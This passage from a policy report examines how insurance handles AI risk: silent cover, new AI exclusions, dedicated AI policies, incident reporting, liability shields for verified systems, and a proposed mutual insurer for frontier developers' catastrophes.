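Insurance may have less effect on adoption in practice. TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function in 2025, before most dedicated policies existed. But most of the organisations surveyed were still running pilots, so insurance could matter more for how widely they use AI than for whether they use it.

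### Exclusions, silent cover and new policies

Most companies that used AI in 2025 had general policies that neither explicitly covered nor excluded it, which lawyers call "silent AI". In an AIUC-led report, Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in such conventional policies, as Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. They say insurers have left most of this risk unpriced. Some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

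Insurers have started to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that one of them applies to injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include any trained system that can create text, images or code. W.R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff accused it of using AI.

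CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of requests. It is less clear how many policies now contain one. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no plans to use it. In July, the Insurance Services Office was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

Dedicated AI cover is growing. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a public position in 461 of the combinations. About 53% offered cover for the threat, 20% excluded it, and 28% neither offered nor excluded it. These figures probably overstate the cover available, because the researchers counted marketing claims and didn't see the contracts. Limits are also low, usually $25–50 million for specialist policies. A companion study found little relation between the threats insurers cover and those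 that cause incidents. Seven products covered the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, which appeared in none of 3,054 recorded incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

The retailer and the start-up from the earlier examples show how each type of cover affects prevention. Both face a possible $1 million loss, but the start-up has only $400,000.

| Cover for AI failures | Retailer's chance of failure | Start-up's chance of failure |
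|---|---|---|
| Excluded, and the company knows it | 5% | 10% |
| Excluded, but the company thinks it has full cover | 10% | 10% |
| Silent, and the insurer pays in full | 10% | 10% |
| Dedicated, with a flat premium | 10% | 10% |
| Dedicated, with a fair premium that tracks prevention | 5% | 5% |

An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to ask for assurance against it. The retailer still has a good reason to test its agent because it will pay for its own failures, but the start-up has almost no reason to. Silent cover is worse if the retailer feels protected and nobody checks its agent. Exclusions could therefore make solvent companies more careful if they read their policies.

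CSIS argues that exclusions could halt AI adoption, because many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as forbidden. Fathom funded the CSIS report and promotes one of its main remedies. The report also cites two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who think such worries are exaggerated because existing policies pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop.

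### Making assurance and insurance work together

Supporters and critics of AI insurance agree that companies should report more incidents. CSIS proposes a voluntary, anonymous database, but would require companies to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The model is American aviation's database, which receives tens of thousands of reports a year and gives people who report mistakes some protection from punishment. Illinois already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. AI incidents may be easier to share than cyber incidents, because a report that an agent invented a medical code, for example, gives attackers nothing to exploit.

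Incident reports would help with the lack of data, but they show the failure rate only if companies also report how much they use AI.

CSIS also wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems, so that insurers can see what they are covering. Apart from the question of who pays the verifiers, the legal reward for verification is a problem. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a company with a verified system was not liable for harms in the verified category, and a victim would need clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct to overcome that presumption. Insurers would then pay fewer claims even if the system failed as often as before.

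Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects in AI Frontiers that such a shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow one to do whatever earns the shield. CSIS replies that an insurer relying on the verification would still have its own money at stake. This reply is less persuasive for Ohio, because the presumption would protect much of that money. Connecticut's pilot, which only gives verification some weight as evidence in court, leaves more of the broad incentive in place.

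Trout would require only the few companies that build the most advanced models to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. A company couldn't use an insurer it owns alone. Trout would prefer the developers to set up a mutual insurer that they own together. If they failed to do so, the government could make insurers offer the cover jointly.

This plan answers several of Schwarcz and Wolff's points. A single insurer with a few very large policies could afford to inspect each developer, would have no rival undercutting it and could borrow engineers from its members. The plan would also put the cost of a shared fault on the company able to fix it. But the cover would be expensive. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and at those rates $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year. Trout contrasts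 the plan with a broad requirement for many companies to carry about $100 million of cover, under which insurers would probably do little checking and wait for claims.

The mutual would do little for the refund agent, because Trout's proposal excludes routine product failures. It is also limited for the largest catastrophes. Weil, who favours compulsory insurance too, points out that an insurer facing a catastrophe far larger than its assets is itself judgment-proof, so it has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

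Schwarcz and Wolff prefer direct rules that require companies to report harms and to test and audit their systems. These rules would apply to companies whose insurers exclude AI and to those with no insurance. But regulators would have to decide which tests to require, and Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers. Trout makes the same point and adds that nearly all the expertise is inside the AI companies.

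Compulsory audits could also improve insurance. If every applicant already had a recent audit, an insurer could ask to see it without losing customers to a less demanding rival. The insurer would still have to use the results in setting the premium, which cyber insurers often failed to do.
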